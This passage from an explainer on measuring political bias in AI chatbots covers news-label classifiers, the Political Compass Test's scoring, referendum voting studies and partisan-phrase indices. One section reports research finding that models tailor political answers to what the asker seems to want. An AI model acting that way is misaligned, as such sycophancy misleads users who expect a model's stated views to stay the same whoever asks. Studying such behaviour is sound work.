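Errors caused by writing style do not disappear. Chatbots write differently from journalists, and a classifier that has learned the house styles of 73 outlets might match chatbot prose most closely to that of outlets on the left. Trhlik and Stenetorp included sport as a control because it usually has little to do with politics, yet they report that the average shift was to the left regardless of category. A leftward shift in sport articles would be more likely to come from style than from politics.

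There is also evidence that the classifiers detected some politics. For every instruction-following model except Gemma Instruct, left-wing instructions produced the furthest-left scores and right-wing instructions the furthest-right, so the classifiers passed a known-groups test. The main pattern remained when the researchers used five language models to score the articles instead. The classifiers can therefore probably tell that one AI article is further left than another, but the distance between AI and human articles is less certain because it reflects style as well as politics.

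### When disagreement counts as bias

Some studies instead ask a language model to rate news articles, treat each outlet's rating as correct for its articles, and count any difference between the two ratings as the model's bias.

In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (January 2026), Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues gave 26 models political quizzes and also had them rate about 1,000 English-language articles from −3 (far left) to +3 (far right). They collected the articles from October to December 2025 and gave each model the headline and opening paragraph. The reference labels came from Ground News, which gives every article its outlet's label.

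The mean error was −0.26, so on average the models placed articles about a quarter of a point to the left of the Ground News labels. Accuracy varied widely between categories. The article counts below are estimates, calculated by dividing the number of ratings in each category by 26.

| Ground News label | Articles (approximate) | Models gave the same label |
|---|---|---|
| Far left | 3 | 19.2% |
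| Left | 55 | 42.4% |
| Lean left | 311 | 31.4% |
| Centre | 353 | 47.6% |
| Lean right | 175 | 19.9% |
| Right | 130 | 25.5% |
| Far right | 28 | 2.1% |

Sakhawat and colleagues emphasise that the models were nine times as likely to label far-left articles correctly as far-right ones, but there were only about three far-left articles. The models labelled far-left articles correctly 15 times out of 78 and far-right articles 15 times out of 728. All 15 correct far-left labels could have been for the same article. The other categories are better evidence that the models agreed with the labels more often on the left, though the gaps are much smaller.

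The models didn't mistake far-right articles for left-wing ones, either. No rating could be higher than +3, so the average error of 1.88 for these articles means their average rating was +1.12, or about lean right.

The mean error of −0.26 could come from the labels, the short excerpts or the models themselves.

The labels can make a model look biased even if it makes no mistakes. Suppose three outlets publish the same plain report of a storm, and Ground News labels the outlets −1, 0 and +2. A model correctly rates all three reports 0. Measured against the labels, its errors are +1, 0 and −2, which average −0.33. The model looks left-leaning only because the outlet on the right is further from the centre than the outlet on the left.

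The audit's articles had a similar imbalance. About 84% of those on the left were only "lean left", while nearly half of those on the right were "right" or "far right". The average label was +0.09, so a model that rated every article 0 would have had a mean error of −0.09, about a third of the error Sakhawat and colleagues found.

Short excerpts would push ratings towards the centre, because an opening paragraph often contains only the basic facts of a story. With these labels, that would make the models look more left-leaning. But a push towards the centre can't explain the whole result, because the models' average rating was about −0.17, which is left of the centre as well as left of the labels.

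The models don't closely agree with the labels even when given longer texts. In *Left, Right, or Center?*, Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the titles and text of 12,000 articles from Baly's collection, with equal numbers from the left, centre and right. Guessing would have matched a third of the labels. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, matched 48.0% and GPT-5 matched 47.5%, while Ministral 3 did no better than guessing. All the commercial models chose "centre" too often. They may have missed subtle slant, but many articles may also have been less partisan than their labels.

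At least part of the error in Sakhawat and colleagues' audit comes from the models, because all 26 rated the same articles and were scored against the same labels. Their mean errors ranged from −1.06 for Phi-3.5 to +0.09 for GPT-5 nano, with GPT-5 at −0.33 and GPT-4o at −0.07. Bad labels and short excerpts can't explain why one model rated the articles further left than another, but they do make it impossible to say which model was closest to the truth. To find out, the researchers would have needed people from both parties to rate the same excerpts without knowing the outlets.

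A model's labelling error is also not a measure of its own politics. Grok 4 had the most centrist economic score of the 26 models on the Political Compass Test, but its labelling error was −0.38. Gemini 2.5 Pro was furthest to the left on the same test but had a smaller error of −0.21. Across all the models, Sakhawat and colleagues found almost no relationship between economic scores on the test and errors on economic news.

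### Models may already know the ratings

AllSides and Media Bias/Fact Check publish their ratings online, and language models are trained on huge amounts of online text. A model's training data may therefore include the ratings that researchers later use to check it.

This makes agreement between a model and a rater circular. If AllSides misjudges an outlet and a model has read the AllSides page, the model can repeat the mistake, and the match will look like evidence that both are right.

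Hernandes and Corsi (2024), in *LLMs Left, right, and center*, showed that a model can closely match an outlet's bias rating without being given its content. They gave GPT-4 (the November 2023 version) the web addresses of 5,877 news sources, with no articles or internet access, and asked it to rate each source on a seven-point scale. Its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.89 with those of Media Bias/Fact Check and were on average 0.08 of a point further left.

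GPT-4 had only the addresses, so anything else it used to rate the outlets must have come from its training. That could include Media Bias/Fact Check's own pages, other people's descriptions of the outlets, or articles the outlets had published, and the experiment can't separate these sources.

The model could also give no rating, and it rated only 1,975 of the sources, about a third. Obscure sites were left unrated more often, as one would expect if the ratings were based on reputation. So were sites that Media Bias/Fact Check places near the centre, so the model's ratings would make the news media look more polarised than they are.

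GPT-4 placed The Economist right of centre, however, while Media Bias/Fact Check had it in the centre and AllSides and Ad Fontes had it slightly to the left, so GPT-4 wasn't simply copying one rater. When Hernandes and Corsi asked for a reason, GPT-4's answer was that the magazine supports free markets, though some of its social positions are liberal.

Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt (2026), in *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, looked for direct signs that models had learned the ratings. They had three open models rate 47 named American and German outlets and briefly explain each answer. GPT-OSS 120B named AllSides or Media Bias/Fact Check in 1.8% of its explanations. This shows that the model had learned about the raters, but 1.8% is only a minimum for how often it used their ratings, since a model can use a rating without naming its source.

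All three models agreed more closely with Media Bias/Fact Check than with the public's views. Wenzel Neves and colleagues treat Media Bias/Fact Check as the expert opinion, so this could mean that the models' output matches expert judgement. It could also mean that the models' training data included some of the thousands of ratings published on the Media Bias/Fact Check website.

The same problem affects studies that use a language model to confirm a classifier's results. In Trhlik and Stenetorp's study, the classifiers were trained on AllSides labels, and the language models that checked them may also have been trained on text from AllSides. Agreement between the two methods is still useful because it shows that the result doesn't depend on one program's quirks. But if AllSides labels some kinds of writing wrongly, both methods could repeat the error.

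### When a topic counts as a side

Models can also pick up associations between topics and parties. *Media Bias Detector* (Wang, Haider and colleagues, 2025) describes a website that uses GPT-4o to label articles from ten major publishers as closer to the Democrats or the Republicans. When the researchers asked the model to explain its labels, they found that it linked climate change and women's healthcare with Democrats, and immigration and crime with Republicans, whatever the article argued. A story in favour of admitting more refugees might therefore get a Republican label.

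The definition may be part of the problem. Wang and colleagues define political lean as how far an article aligns with the "viewpoints, policies, or concerns" of either party. Immigration is a major Republican concern, so a model is arguably following that definition when it labels an article about immigration as Republican. But the label then describes the article's topic, and readers will probably take it to mean that the article favours Republicans.

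An association of this kind can produce a slant from neutral texts. Suppose a chatbot writes 20 perfectly balanced answers, and an AI labeller places anything about climate change at −0.5 and anything about immigration at +0.5. With ten answers on each topic, the average is zero. With 15 on climate change and five on immigration, it is

(15 × −0.5 + 5 × 0.5) / 20 = −0.25

This is almost the same as the mean error in the audit of 26 models. It is unknown whether topics contributed to that error, but a different mix of stories could have changed it.

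Topic associations can also make a finding look more detailed than it is. Wang and colleagues suggest that their tool might show the Wall Street Journal as neutral overall but more Republican on immigration and slightly more Democratic on the environment and reproductive rights. If the newspaper's slant really varies by topic, a single outlet rating hides that variation. But a labeller that reacted only to topics would produce the same pattern for a newspaper with no slant.

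Reviewers check samples of the website's labels, but they see the model's answer first and decide whether it is reasonable. Wang and colleagues chose this method because sensible people often disagree about an article's lean. But a reviewer may accept a label they would not have chosen, especially if they make the same association between topic and party as the model.

Wang and colleagues argue that differences between labels are more informative than the labels themselves, particularly when the articles cover the same event. This addresses the topic problem well, because any error caused by the topic should be about the same for every article on that event.

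### Taking away the name

GPT-4 came close to Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings when given only an outlet's web address. The nine models in Kennedy and colleagues' study were given the articles but no field naming the outlet, and each matched fewer than half of the labels. This suggests that models are better at reproducing an outlet's reputation than at detecting slant in a text. The comparison is rough, though, because the studies used different models, raters and measures of agreement.

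A fairer test would have the same model rate each article three times, in separate chats: once with no outlet name, once with the real name and once with a false one. Suppose it rates a report on a tax bill 0 with no name, +1.5 under the name Fox News and −0.8 under the name The Guardian. The text is the same each time, so the 2.3-point difference comes from the names. If the three ratings are about the same, they are based on the text.

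Deleting the outlet's name from the top of the page isn't enough to hide the source, because articles often mention their own outlet, quote its earlier reporting or name its journalists. Even after Baly and colleagues had removed such clues, BERT could identify most outlets. Researchers should also ask the model to guess who published each article, then check whether its ratings are closer to the outlet's label when the guess is right. If they are, the model may still be using the outlet's reputation.

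The ratings made without outlet names matter for scoring a chatbot's answers, because those answers have no outlet name to give the labeller a hint. To check these ratings, researchers need to compare them with the judgements of people who read the same text, also without a name. If researchers used the outlet's label instead, a model that correctly rated a partisan outlet's article as neutral would be marked wrong.

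## What do political quizzes measure in a model?

A political quiz supplies both the questions and the scoring, so a researcher can give one to a chatbot without needing outlet ratings or labelled articles. But the quiz's makers designed it for people, and a model's score can depend on how the researcher asks, who seems to be asking and which quiz the researcher chose.

### How the Political Compass Test works

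The Political Compass website introduced its test in 2001. Its makers added a social axis to the left-right one because a party can be left-wing on economics and still authoritarian.

The Political Compass Test has 62 one-sentence statements, such as "all authority should be questioned". *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) counts 14 on the economy, 18 on personal social values, 12 on wider society, seven on the taker's country and the world, six on sex and five on religion. The taker must answer each with "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The test gives two scores from −10 to +10, one running from economic left to right and the other from libertarian to authoritarian.

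The quiz's makers don't publish the scoring formula, but *Navigating the digital spectrum* reconstructed it by submitting 372 sets of random answers to the website, fitting a formula to 322 of the results and testing it on the other 50. The formula's predictions were typically off by about 0.003 points. Each score turns out to be a sum in which every answer adds or subtracts a fixed number of points.

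Eighteen statements affect the economic score, 43 affect the social score, and one, about restricting monopolies, affects neither. Changing one economic answer from one extreme to the other moves the economic score by 1.11 points on average, while the same change to a social answer moves the social score by 0.47, so the economic score is noisier. A program that picked its answers at random would average zero, but its economic score would be more than two points from zero about a third of the time, so a small economic lean in a single run is weak evidence of slant.

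The social axis has a different weakness, an imbalance in how its statements are scored. Agreement counts as left for half of the economic statements and right for the other half, but on the social axis it counts in one direction for 31 statements and in the other for only 12. A program that answered "strongly disagree" to everything would therefore score zero on the economic axis but more than four points away from zero on the social axis.

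### What a score of zero means

Zero on the Political Compass Test is the midpoint of a scoring formula, not the average score of Americans or any other population.

Suppose a quiz includes the statement "the rich are too highly taxed", and most people in some country disagree. The typical citizen then scores left of zero on that statement. If the whole quiz consisted of statements like this, a model that answered exactly like the typical citizen would look left-wing.

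The makers describe their test as applicable to all democracies, but the political centre differs from one democracy to another, so the test's single zero point can't match them all. They also reject calls to narrow the scale to fit current politics. That makes sense for comparing today's parties with a wide range of possible views, but every major party in a country could then fall on the same side of zero. The statements seem to have changed little since 2001, although some issues that divided voters then no longer do, and newer divisive issues are missing.

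A score near zero can also mean that a model isn't responding to the statements at all. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, the smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, looked the most centrist because its answers had almost nothing to do with the statements. It scored almost exactly at the centre, and half of its individual answers pointed in the libertarian-left direction that earlier studies had reported, which is what chance would produce. For the largest Gemma model, about 70% did.

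Other quizzes are more closely tied to real voters or parties. The Pew Research Center built its *Political Party Quiz* from national survey questions whose answers were consistently associated with Americans' party identification (Piccorossi, 2012).

Voting-advice questionnaires compare a person's answers with the positions of parties in an election. According to the University of Siegen, participants draft statements for Germany's Wahl-O-Mat with advice from journalists and political scientists. The statements must be easy to understand, matter to citizens and divide the parties. The parties then state their positions on 60 to 80 of them. Vox Pop Labs, which runs a similar tool called Vote Compass, publishes its methods for selecting questions, placing parties and calculating scores.

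Quizzes that match answers to parties' positions can show which parties a model agrees with most, without anyone having to decide where the centre is. The result still depends on the choice of statements, and it applies only to parties in the country the quiz covers.

### Forced choices and free answers

Röttger and colleagues found 12 earlier studies that had given the Political Compass Test to language models. Ten of them had used prompts meant to force the model to pick one of the four answers. In January 2024 the team tested ten models without forcing them to choose. Newer models have since replaced those ten.

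When the prompt listed the four answers but didn't require the model to pick one, every model often failed to choose. Three of the four GPT models never chose, and even the most compliant model, a version of Mistral 7B, gave no usable answer about a quarter of the time. Of the 100 unusable responses the researchers read, 95 included a statement that the model couldn't express an opinion, and 63 included arguments for both sides.

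The researchers then tried increasingly forceful instructions, including "or I will lose my job". GPT-3.5 usually picked an answer, while GPT-4 almost never did. A score from a forced test therefore omits the important fact that most of the models avoided taking sides when they could.

Forced-choice questions can make sense for people. Pew Research Center's *Why the typology quiz questions are asked the way they are* says that the either-or questions in its own quiz help show how a person's values on different subjects are related. This assumes the person has values to report, even if neither option fits them well. If a model would normally explain both sides, its forced answer may be a poor guide to what users will read.

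Small changes in wording also mattered. Röttger and colleagues asked for the model's "view", "opinion" or "perspective", among other variations, and kept everything else the same. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". Its answer changed in this way on 23 of the 62 statements. Its overall position moved by as much as three points, further than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test makers' chart for the 2020 election. But it stayed in the libertarian-left quarter under every wording, as did Mistral 7B.

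The researchers also asked these two models to take a clear stance in free-form writing, such as a blog post. GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing in the multiple-choice version to mostly disagreeing in its own prose on 19 statements, and Mistral did so on 23. Neither model switched from disagreeing to agreeing on any statement. Most of these changes moved the models to the right on economics and towards the libertarian end of the social axis.

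This shift may have come from disagreeing more often when writing freely, rather than from a change in politics. If a model disagrees more often, its social score will move, because agreement counts in the same direction for most social statements. Its economic score could also move to the right if it starts on the left, because most of the statements it agrees with, and could start disagreeing with, are left-wing.

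The 2026 experiments with Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models suggest that these problems persist. Changing the language of the test often shifted scores by 0.5 to 0.8 points, with no clear divide between widely and less widely spoken languages. Asking a model to answer in prose before choosing an option also changed its score, although that comparison had only 12 exactly matched pairs of prompts per model.

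The same team told the models to answer as centrists. The largest Gemma model then chose "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" for about a quarter of the statements, down from about 60%. It still agreed and disagreed with mostly the same statements, so a score closer to zero would mainly reflect milder answers.

### What the axes measure

A quiz can give consistent results even if the names of its axes are misleading. In an audit that also tested how models label news, Sakhawat and colleagues gave each of 26 models three online quizzes ten times. The quizzes were the Political Compass Test; SapplyValues, which has separate axes for economics, authority and cultural progressivism; and 8 Values, which has four axes.

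If the social axis of the Political Compass Test measures attitudes to authority, it should agree with the authority axis of SapplyValues. Across the 26 models, the correlations were:

| Political Compass Test | SapplyValues | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Social (authoritarian is positive) | Authority | 0.054 |
| Social (authoritarian is positive) | Progressive | −0.643 |
| Economic (right is positive) | Economic (right is positive) | 0.550 |

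Models that scored as more libertarian on the Political Compass Test tended to be more progressive on SapplyValues, but were no less favourable to authority. Sakhawat and colleagues conclude that, for language models, the Political Compass's social axis mainly captures cultural traditionalism. That would fit the test's content, since almost half of its statements are about sex, religion and personal values. A headline calling a chatbot "libertarian" based on this score could mislead readers about its answers on surveillance or police powers.

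With only 26 models, the true correlation with the authority axis could plausibly be between about −0.34 and 0.43. All but one of the models fell in the same quarter of the Political Compass chart, and correlations tend to be weaker when the cases are similar. The low correlation also doesn't establish which quiz is at fault, since the SapplyValues authority axis may not measure attitudes to authority well either.

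Even the economic axes agreed only moderately, with the scores on one quiz accounting for about 30% of the variation in the other.

### The effect of who is asking

Language models are often sycophantic, meaning they adjust their answers to what the user seems to want. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) tested whether this affects answers to political quizzes. They gave the same questions to GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, but changed what the asker said about themselves.

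The researchers used the Political Compass Test, Pew's typology quiz, and questions from Pew's national surveys. They knew how supporters of each party had answered the survey questions, so they could check whether a model's answers were closer to those of Democrats or Republicans. The main comparison used the 500 questions with the largest gaps between the parties' answers.

| What the asker said | Share of questions on which models were closer to Democrats |
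|---|---|
| Nothing | 70–77% |
| "As a progressive Democrat, I want your view" | 85–93% |
| "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" | 14–43% |

A four-word self-description moved every model from the Democratic side to the Republican side. On the Political Compass Test, which Törnberg and Schimmel scored from −2 (left) to +2 (right), GPT-5 moved from −1.07 to +0.47. Four other models crossed the midpoint, while GPT-4o moved right but stayed left of it.

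When the asker claimed to be a university researcher, the results hardly changed. This could be because the models already respond to a bare quiz question as if it came from a researcher. Törnberg and Schimmel asked the models to describe the likely asker, and 94% of the responses named a researcher, pollster or academic. They also asked the models which answer the person wanted to hear. With no information about the asker, the models picked the Democrats' preferred option 75% of the time, close to the 87% for a self-described progressive.

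Törnberg and Schimmel therefore argue that part of the usual left-wing score comes from the model accommodating an asker it treats as left-leaning. Their data fit this explanation but don't prove it. When a model guesses what someone wants to hear, it may just repeat the answer it would have given anyway. The model may also have treated "as a conservative Republican" as a request for a conservative's answer.

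The shift to the right was eight times as large as the shift to the left, by one measure of distance between sets of answers. Some of that gap is expected because a model that already matches Democrats on three quarters of the questions has little room to move further left. Törnberg and Schimmel also found that models that started further left moved further right for a conservative. That pattern is fragile because it is based on only six models, and it results partly from the calculation, which also uses the starting score to measure the change.

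Whatever the explanation, a quiz score from a model told nothing about the asker can be accurate for that situation and still be a poor guide to what a conservative user will see.

### From a questionnaire to a vote

Quiz scores would matter more if they predicted how models handle real political decisions. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) tested whether they do in Switzerland, where citizens vote on national proposals several times a year.

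The study began with Smartvote, a Swiss voting-advice questionnaire with 75 policy questions. Barmettler gave it to models between January 2025 and March 2026 and compared the answers of 66 of them with those of 184 elected members of parliament. The models generally agreed most with left-wing parties and least with the right-wing Swiss People's Party. This matches earlier work. According to Barmettler's review, models agreed with left-wing parties more than 75% of the time on Germany's 2025 Wahl-O-Mat.

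Barmettler then gave nine leading models the official summaries of 48 national referendums held between March 2021 and March 2026, and told them to vote yes or no. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused almost every time, so Barmettler compared the votes of the other eight, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, with the parties' official recommendations.

On the questionnaire, these eight models agreed with the left-wing Social Democrats four percentage points more than with the Centre party, but on the referendums they agreed with the Centre party 22 points more. All eight shifted away from the left-wing pattern. Unlike the others, Claude agreed most with the Green Liberals, a centrist party, on both tests.

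A model's position on the questionnaire also didn't predict whether its votes were closer to the left or the right. The correlation was −0.25, but eight models are too few to rule out a moderately strong relationship in either direction. The models had also clustered tightly on Smartvote, which left only small differences to predict from. The evidence that the average position changed is much stronger than the evidence that one test can't predict the other.

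The two tests also used different answer scales. Smartvote allows "rather yes" and "rather no", and under Barmettler's formula two people who give those opposite answers still count as 75% in agreement, while two people who vote differently in a referendum count as 0%. This difference makes the drop in agreement hard to interpret. It could also have reversed a four-point lead, but it is less likely to explain a 26-point swing.

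Some of the shift probably came from a tendency to reject change. Grok voted no on 45 of the 48 proposals and Mistral on 40. Both voted no at similar rates whether a yes vote was the progressive or the conservative choice. Left-wing parties recommend change more often, so a model that usually votes no will disagree with them more. If a left-wing party backed 30 of the 48 proposals and a centrist party backed 20, a model that always voted no would agree with the left-wing party 18 times and the centrist party 28 times, whatever the proposals were about.

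The models may also have memorized the results. GPT-5.4's answers matched the winning side in 47 of the 48 votes. Barmettler found no significant drop in accuracy on votes held after a model's release, but there were few such votes. If centrist parties are usually on the winning side, a model that reproduced memorized results would also look centrist.

Barmettler suggests that models may favour progressive principles but become cautious when a proposal involves real trade-offs. But when Chen, Elderson Nosti and colleagues asked models to vote on 2,701 Dutch, 10,584 Norwegian and 2,480 Spanish parliamentary motions, the models still came out centre-left or centrist, and agreed with left-wing parties more than with conservative ones. Most of those models were small and all were older than Barmettler's, which might explain the difference. Even so, the lean to the left doesn't always disappear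 when a model votes on a real proposal.

### What repeated runs can show

The best defence of quizzes is that their results differ consistently between models. Sakhawat and colleagues measured this with a statistic called eta squared:

η² = variation between the models' average scores / total variation in scores

The result would be 1 if each model got the same score on every run and different models got different scores. It ranged from 0.877 to 0.955 across the axes of the three quizzes, so differences between models accounted for roughly 90% of the variation in scores, and random differences between runs accounted for the rest.

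This supports comparisons between models on the same quiz. It also helps to separate a model's rank from its distance from zero, as three models' average economic scores show:

| Model | Political Compass Test (negative is left) | SapplyValues (negative is left) | 8 Values (above 50 is left) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | −0.4 | +1.5 | 47.8 |
| Command R | −1.4 | −2.8 | 58.3 |
| GPT-5 | −5.4 | −2.0 | 75.7 |

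Grok 4 scored left of zero on the Political Compass Test and right of the midpoint on the other two tests, but it was the furthest right of the 26 models on all three. The claim that Grok was further right than its competitors is therefore much better supported than any claim about whether it was left or right of centre.

Other rankings change from one quiz to another. GPT-5 was four points to the left of Command R on the Political Compass Test, but slightly to its right on SapplyValues. Both results were repeatable, and GPT-5 got exactly the same economic score on SapplyValues in all ten runs.

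But a quiz can be repeatable and still not be valid. One that scored each model by the number of letters in its name would have a perfect eta squared of 1 without measuring anything about the models' politics.

The figure of about 90% also covers only one kind of noise, because Sakhawat and colleagues used a single fixed prompt for each quiz. Their runs don't show how much the scores would change with different wording. Seventeen of the 26 models had economic scores within 2.3 points of one another on the Political Compass Test, and a change of wording moved Mistral 7B's economic score by 2.4 points in Röttger and colleagues' experiment. If new wording moved some models more than others, many of the rankings in the middle could change.

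### Scores that change after neutral training

Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, checked whether fine-tuning (extra training) changed models' quiz scores. They used analysis of variance, which tests whether average scores differ between conditions. Despite the title, they didn't use factor analysis, a method for finding the hidden dimensions behind a set of answers.

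In one study, researchers started with small versions of Llama 3, Mistral, Falcon 3 and Gemma 3. For each of four tasks, such as summarising or answering questions, they trained one copy of a model on political text and another on neutral text. They then ran the Political Compass Test almost 2,700 times, with ten different prompts.

Training on neutral text changed the scores about as often as training on political text did. Across both axes, all four models and all four tasks, scores changed significantly in 26 of 32 comparisons after neutral training and in 24 of 32 after political training. Kamal and colleagues found a similar pattern with 8 Values. Settings that control the randomness of a model's output had little effect, but the wording of the prompt often mattered.

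This looks like a failure of discriminant validity, because learning to summarise neutral text shouldn't change a model's politics. But any further training might weaken the earlier training that taught a model to answer political questions in a particular way, so the quiz could be detecting a real change in its answers. Comparing how the models handle ordinary political requests before and after training would help to distinguish these explanations. The counts also show only how often scores changed, not by how much.

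### A questionnaire with a clearer basis

Some of the problems come from the Political Compass Test itself, and a better questionnaire could avoid them. Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) complain in *Only a Little to the Left* that the test's makers don't explain how they wrote or tested the statements. They also object to loaded wording and to irrelevant statements such as "Astrology accurately explains many things." According to the reconstructed formula, that statement affects the score.

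Faulborn and colleagues instead took political statements from the World Values Survey, which researchers have used for decades to study social attitudes. They tested 11 models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on these statements and on the Political Compass Test. Each statement came in three versions: the original, a rewording, and a reversal that expressed the opposing view. They asked about each version in ten ways, most of which allowed a free answer. A trained classifier labelled each response as agreement, disagreement or neutral.

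For each side's statements, the researchers subtracted the share the model disagreed with from the share it agreed with. They then calculated

slant = (result for right-wing statements − result for left-wing statements) / 2

Suppose a model agrees with 30% of right-wing statements and disagrees with 60%, for a net agreement of −0.3. It agrees with 70% of left-wing statements and disagrees with 20%, for a net agreement of +0.5. Its slant is (−0.3 − 0.5) / 2 = −0.4, on a scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right). A model that agreed or disagreed with every statement would score zero, so this method avoids a problem with the Political Compass Test, where a habit of disagreeing can shift the social score.

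Models trained to follow instructions generally leaned left on both questionnaires, although GPT-4 was close to the centre. GPT-3.5 looked further left on the Political Compass Test than on the World Values Survey. Models without that training averaged close to zero, but their results were unstable. One version of Llama 2 leaned moderately left when the researchers asked for its opinion and strongly right when they asked it to "please respond".

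The new method still relies on judgement. Two of the researchers classified the statements as left-wing or right-wing, and they didn't always agree. GPT-4 wrote the reversals, and some weren't exact opposites. For example, one statement favoured a strong leader who ignores parliament, and its reversal praised leaders who work with parliament and answer to voters. Most people in a democracy would probably agree with the reversal, whatever their politics. Zero on this scale means equal agreement with the left-wing and right-wing statements. That is clearer than the zero of the Political Compass Test, but it still isn't the position of the average voter.

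The two questionnaires also ranked the 11 models somewhat differently. The reported rank correlations imply that about 47 of the 55 possible pairs of models were in the same order on both questionnaires for economic issues, and about 44 for cultural issues. For roughly one pair in five on cultural issues, which model appeared further left depended on the questionnaire.

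## What does resemblance to partisan language show?

Quizzes test a chatbot's stated positions, but most of what users read is its prose. Researchers can score that prose by counting phrases that one party's politicians use much more than the other's. This measure of partisan-language similarity uses what elected politicians have said as its reference, so nobody has to judge the chatbot's text.

### From Congress to newspapers

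The US federal tax on property left at death has two common names. In 2005, Republicans in Congress said "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. *What Drives Media Slant?* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2010) used differences like this to score 433 daily newspapers.

They began with the 1,000 two- and three-word phrases that best separated the parties in the 2005 Congressional Record, the official transcript of debates. For each phrase, they estimated how its use by members of Congress varied with George W. Bush's share of the 2004 vote in the member's district or state. They then found the vote share that best fitted each newspaper's use of the phrases. That vote share is the newspaper's score, an estimate of how Republican its district would be if it were a member of Congress.

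The scores correlated at 0.40 with readers' ratings of the larger newspapers. Among members of Congress, they correlated at 0.61 with the Bush vote. From that second figure, Gentzkow and Shapiro estimated that about 63% of the variation between newspapers was noise. They presented the index as a way to compare newspapers with one another, not with a standard of unbiased reporting.

In *A Measure of Media Bias*, Groseclose and Milyo used an earlier, related method. They compared the think tanks that news outlets cited with those that members of Congress cited. All the outlets they examined, except the *Washington Times* and one Fox News programme, scored to the left of the average member of Congress.

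### From newspapers to chatbots

*Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) applied the idea to AI. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, published it in January 2025. The study covers 20 chat models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and six base models, which predict text but have not been trained to follow instructions. It also includes LeftwingGPT and RightwingGPT, two experimental models trained on politically slanted text.

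The procedure had five steps:

1. Rozado collected remarks from the Congressional Record for 2010 to 2022, removed very common words, and counted how often each party used each two-word phrase.
2. A chi-squared formula gave each phrase a score for how strongly it separated the parties.
3. To remove jargon rarely heard outside Congress, Rozado dropped phrases that weren't among the 200,000 most frequent in a sample of 65,000 *New York Times* articles. The 100 most common phrases in that sample also went, because many were generic terms such as city names.
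4. The 1,000 highest-scoring phrases for each party became the word lists.
5. Each model wrote policy recommendations on 27 topics and comments on 290 public figures, and Rozado measured whether its use of the listed phrases was closer to the Democrats' or the Republicans'.

For the second step, let R and D be the number of times Republicans and Democrats used a phrase, and R′ and D′ the number of times they used all other phrases. The formula, which Gentzkow and Shapiro also used, is

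χ² = (R × D′ − D × R′)² / [(R + D)(R + R′)(D + D′)(R′ + D′)]

If both parties spoke the same amount, this ranks uncommon phrases in almost the same order as a much simpler formula:

(R − D)² / (R + D)

A phrase that Democrats used 90 times and Republicans 10 times would score 64. One that Democrats used nine times and Republicans once would score only 6.4, because so few uses could easily be lopsided by chance. A common phrase that split 550 to 450 would score 10.

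The last step uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), a measure of how much two sets of proportions differ. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. The calculation averages the two sets and measures how far each is from the average:

JSD = ½ × sum of p log₂(p / m) + ½ × sum of q log₂(q / m)

Here p and q are a phrase's shares in the two texts, m is the average of p and q, and each sum covers all the phrases. A model's score is then

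score = JSD(model, Democrats) − JSD(model, Republicans)

A negative score means that the model's vocabulary is closer to the Democrats'. Suppose the lists contain only four phrases, and each party and a chatbot use them 100 times in total. These counts are invented:

| Phrase | Democrats | Republicans | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| gun violence | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| minimum wage | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| balanced budget | 10 | 40 | 20 |
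| southern border | 10 | 40 | 20 |

The chatbot's divergence is 0.035 from the Democrats and 0.125 from the Republicans, so its score is −0.09.

In the real test, the language of all 20 chat models was closer to that of Democrats than Republicans. The base models leaned the same way, but much less. Of the two deliberately slanted models, LeftwingGPT used far more Democratic phrases than Republican ones, while RightwingGPT used only slightly more Republican phrases. The method therefore passed a known-groups test of order, since it placed LeftwingGPT to the left of RightwingGPT.

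The gap between chat models and base models could mean that training a model to be a helpful assistant moves it left. But base models often write incoherent text, which Rozado notes could make any lean look weaker than it is.

### Subjects that count as sides

Phrases like "gun violence" and "balanced budget" reflect a text's topic as well as which party it resembles, so the chatbot in the example could have scored −0.09 without any political lean. If 60 of the 100 questions it was asked were about guns and the minimum wage, 40 were about the budget and the border, and each answer named its subject once, the counts would match the table. With 50 questions of each kind, the score would be zero, and with 75 about guns and wages, it would be −0.23.

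The same thing may have happened with Rozado's prompts. The models had to recommend policies on topics including "voting rights", which was also one of the Democratic phrases. A model that repeated the name of this topic would have scored closer to the Democrats whatever it recommended.

The public figures may have affected the score more than the policy topics did. Each model wrote 30 texts on each of the 27 topics and 15 on each of the 290 people, so about 84% of the texts were about people. A text about a senator who campaigns for gun control will probably contain "gun violence", even if it criticizes the senator. The mix of people on the list could therefore affect the score.

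In an extreme case of this problem, Gentzkow and Shapiro dropped the *Chicago Defender*, a Black newspaper, because its score was more than 13 standard deviations from the average. Much of that gap came from one phrase, "African American", whose use in Congress strongly predicted liberal politics. Rozado lists the plural, "African Americans", as a Democratic phrase, so a chatbot's account of Black history could count as Democratic language.

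Counting phrases also doesn't capture what a text says about the subject. A chatbot that argued at length against raising the minimum wage would use the phrase "minimum wage" many times, and each use would count as Democratic language.

These problems matter less for comparisons between models, because every model wrote about the same topics and people. But they could put the scores of a whole group of models on one side of zero.

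### Where ordinary English falls on the scale

A score of zero means a model's use of the listed phrases is equally far from each party's. Zero would be a good neutral point only if ordinary, non-partisan writing also scored zero.

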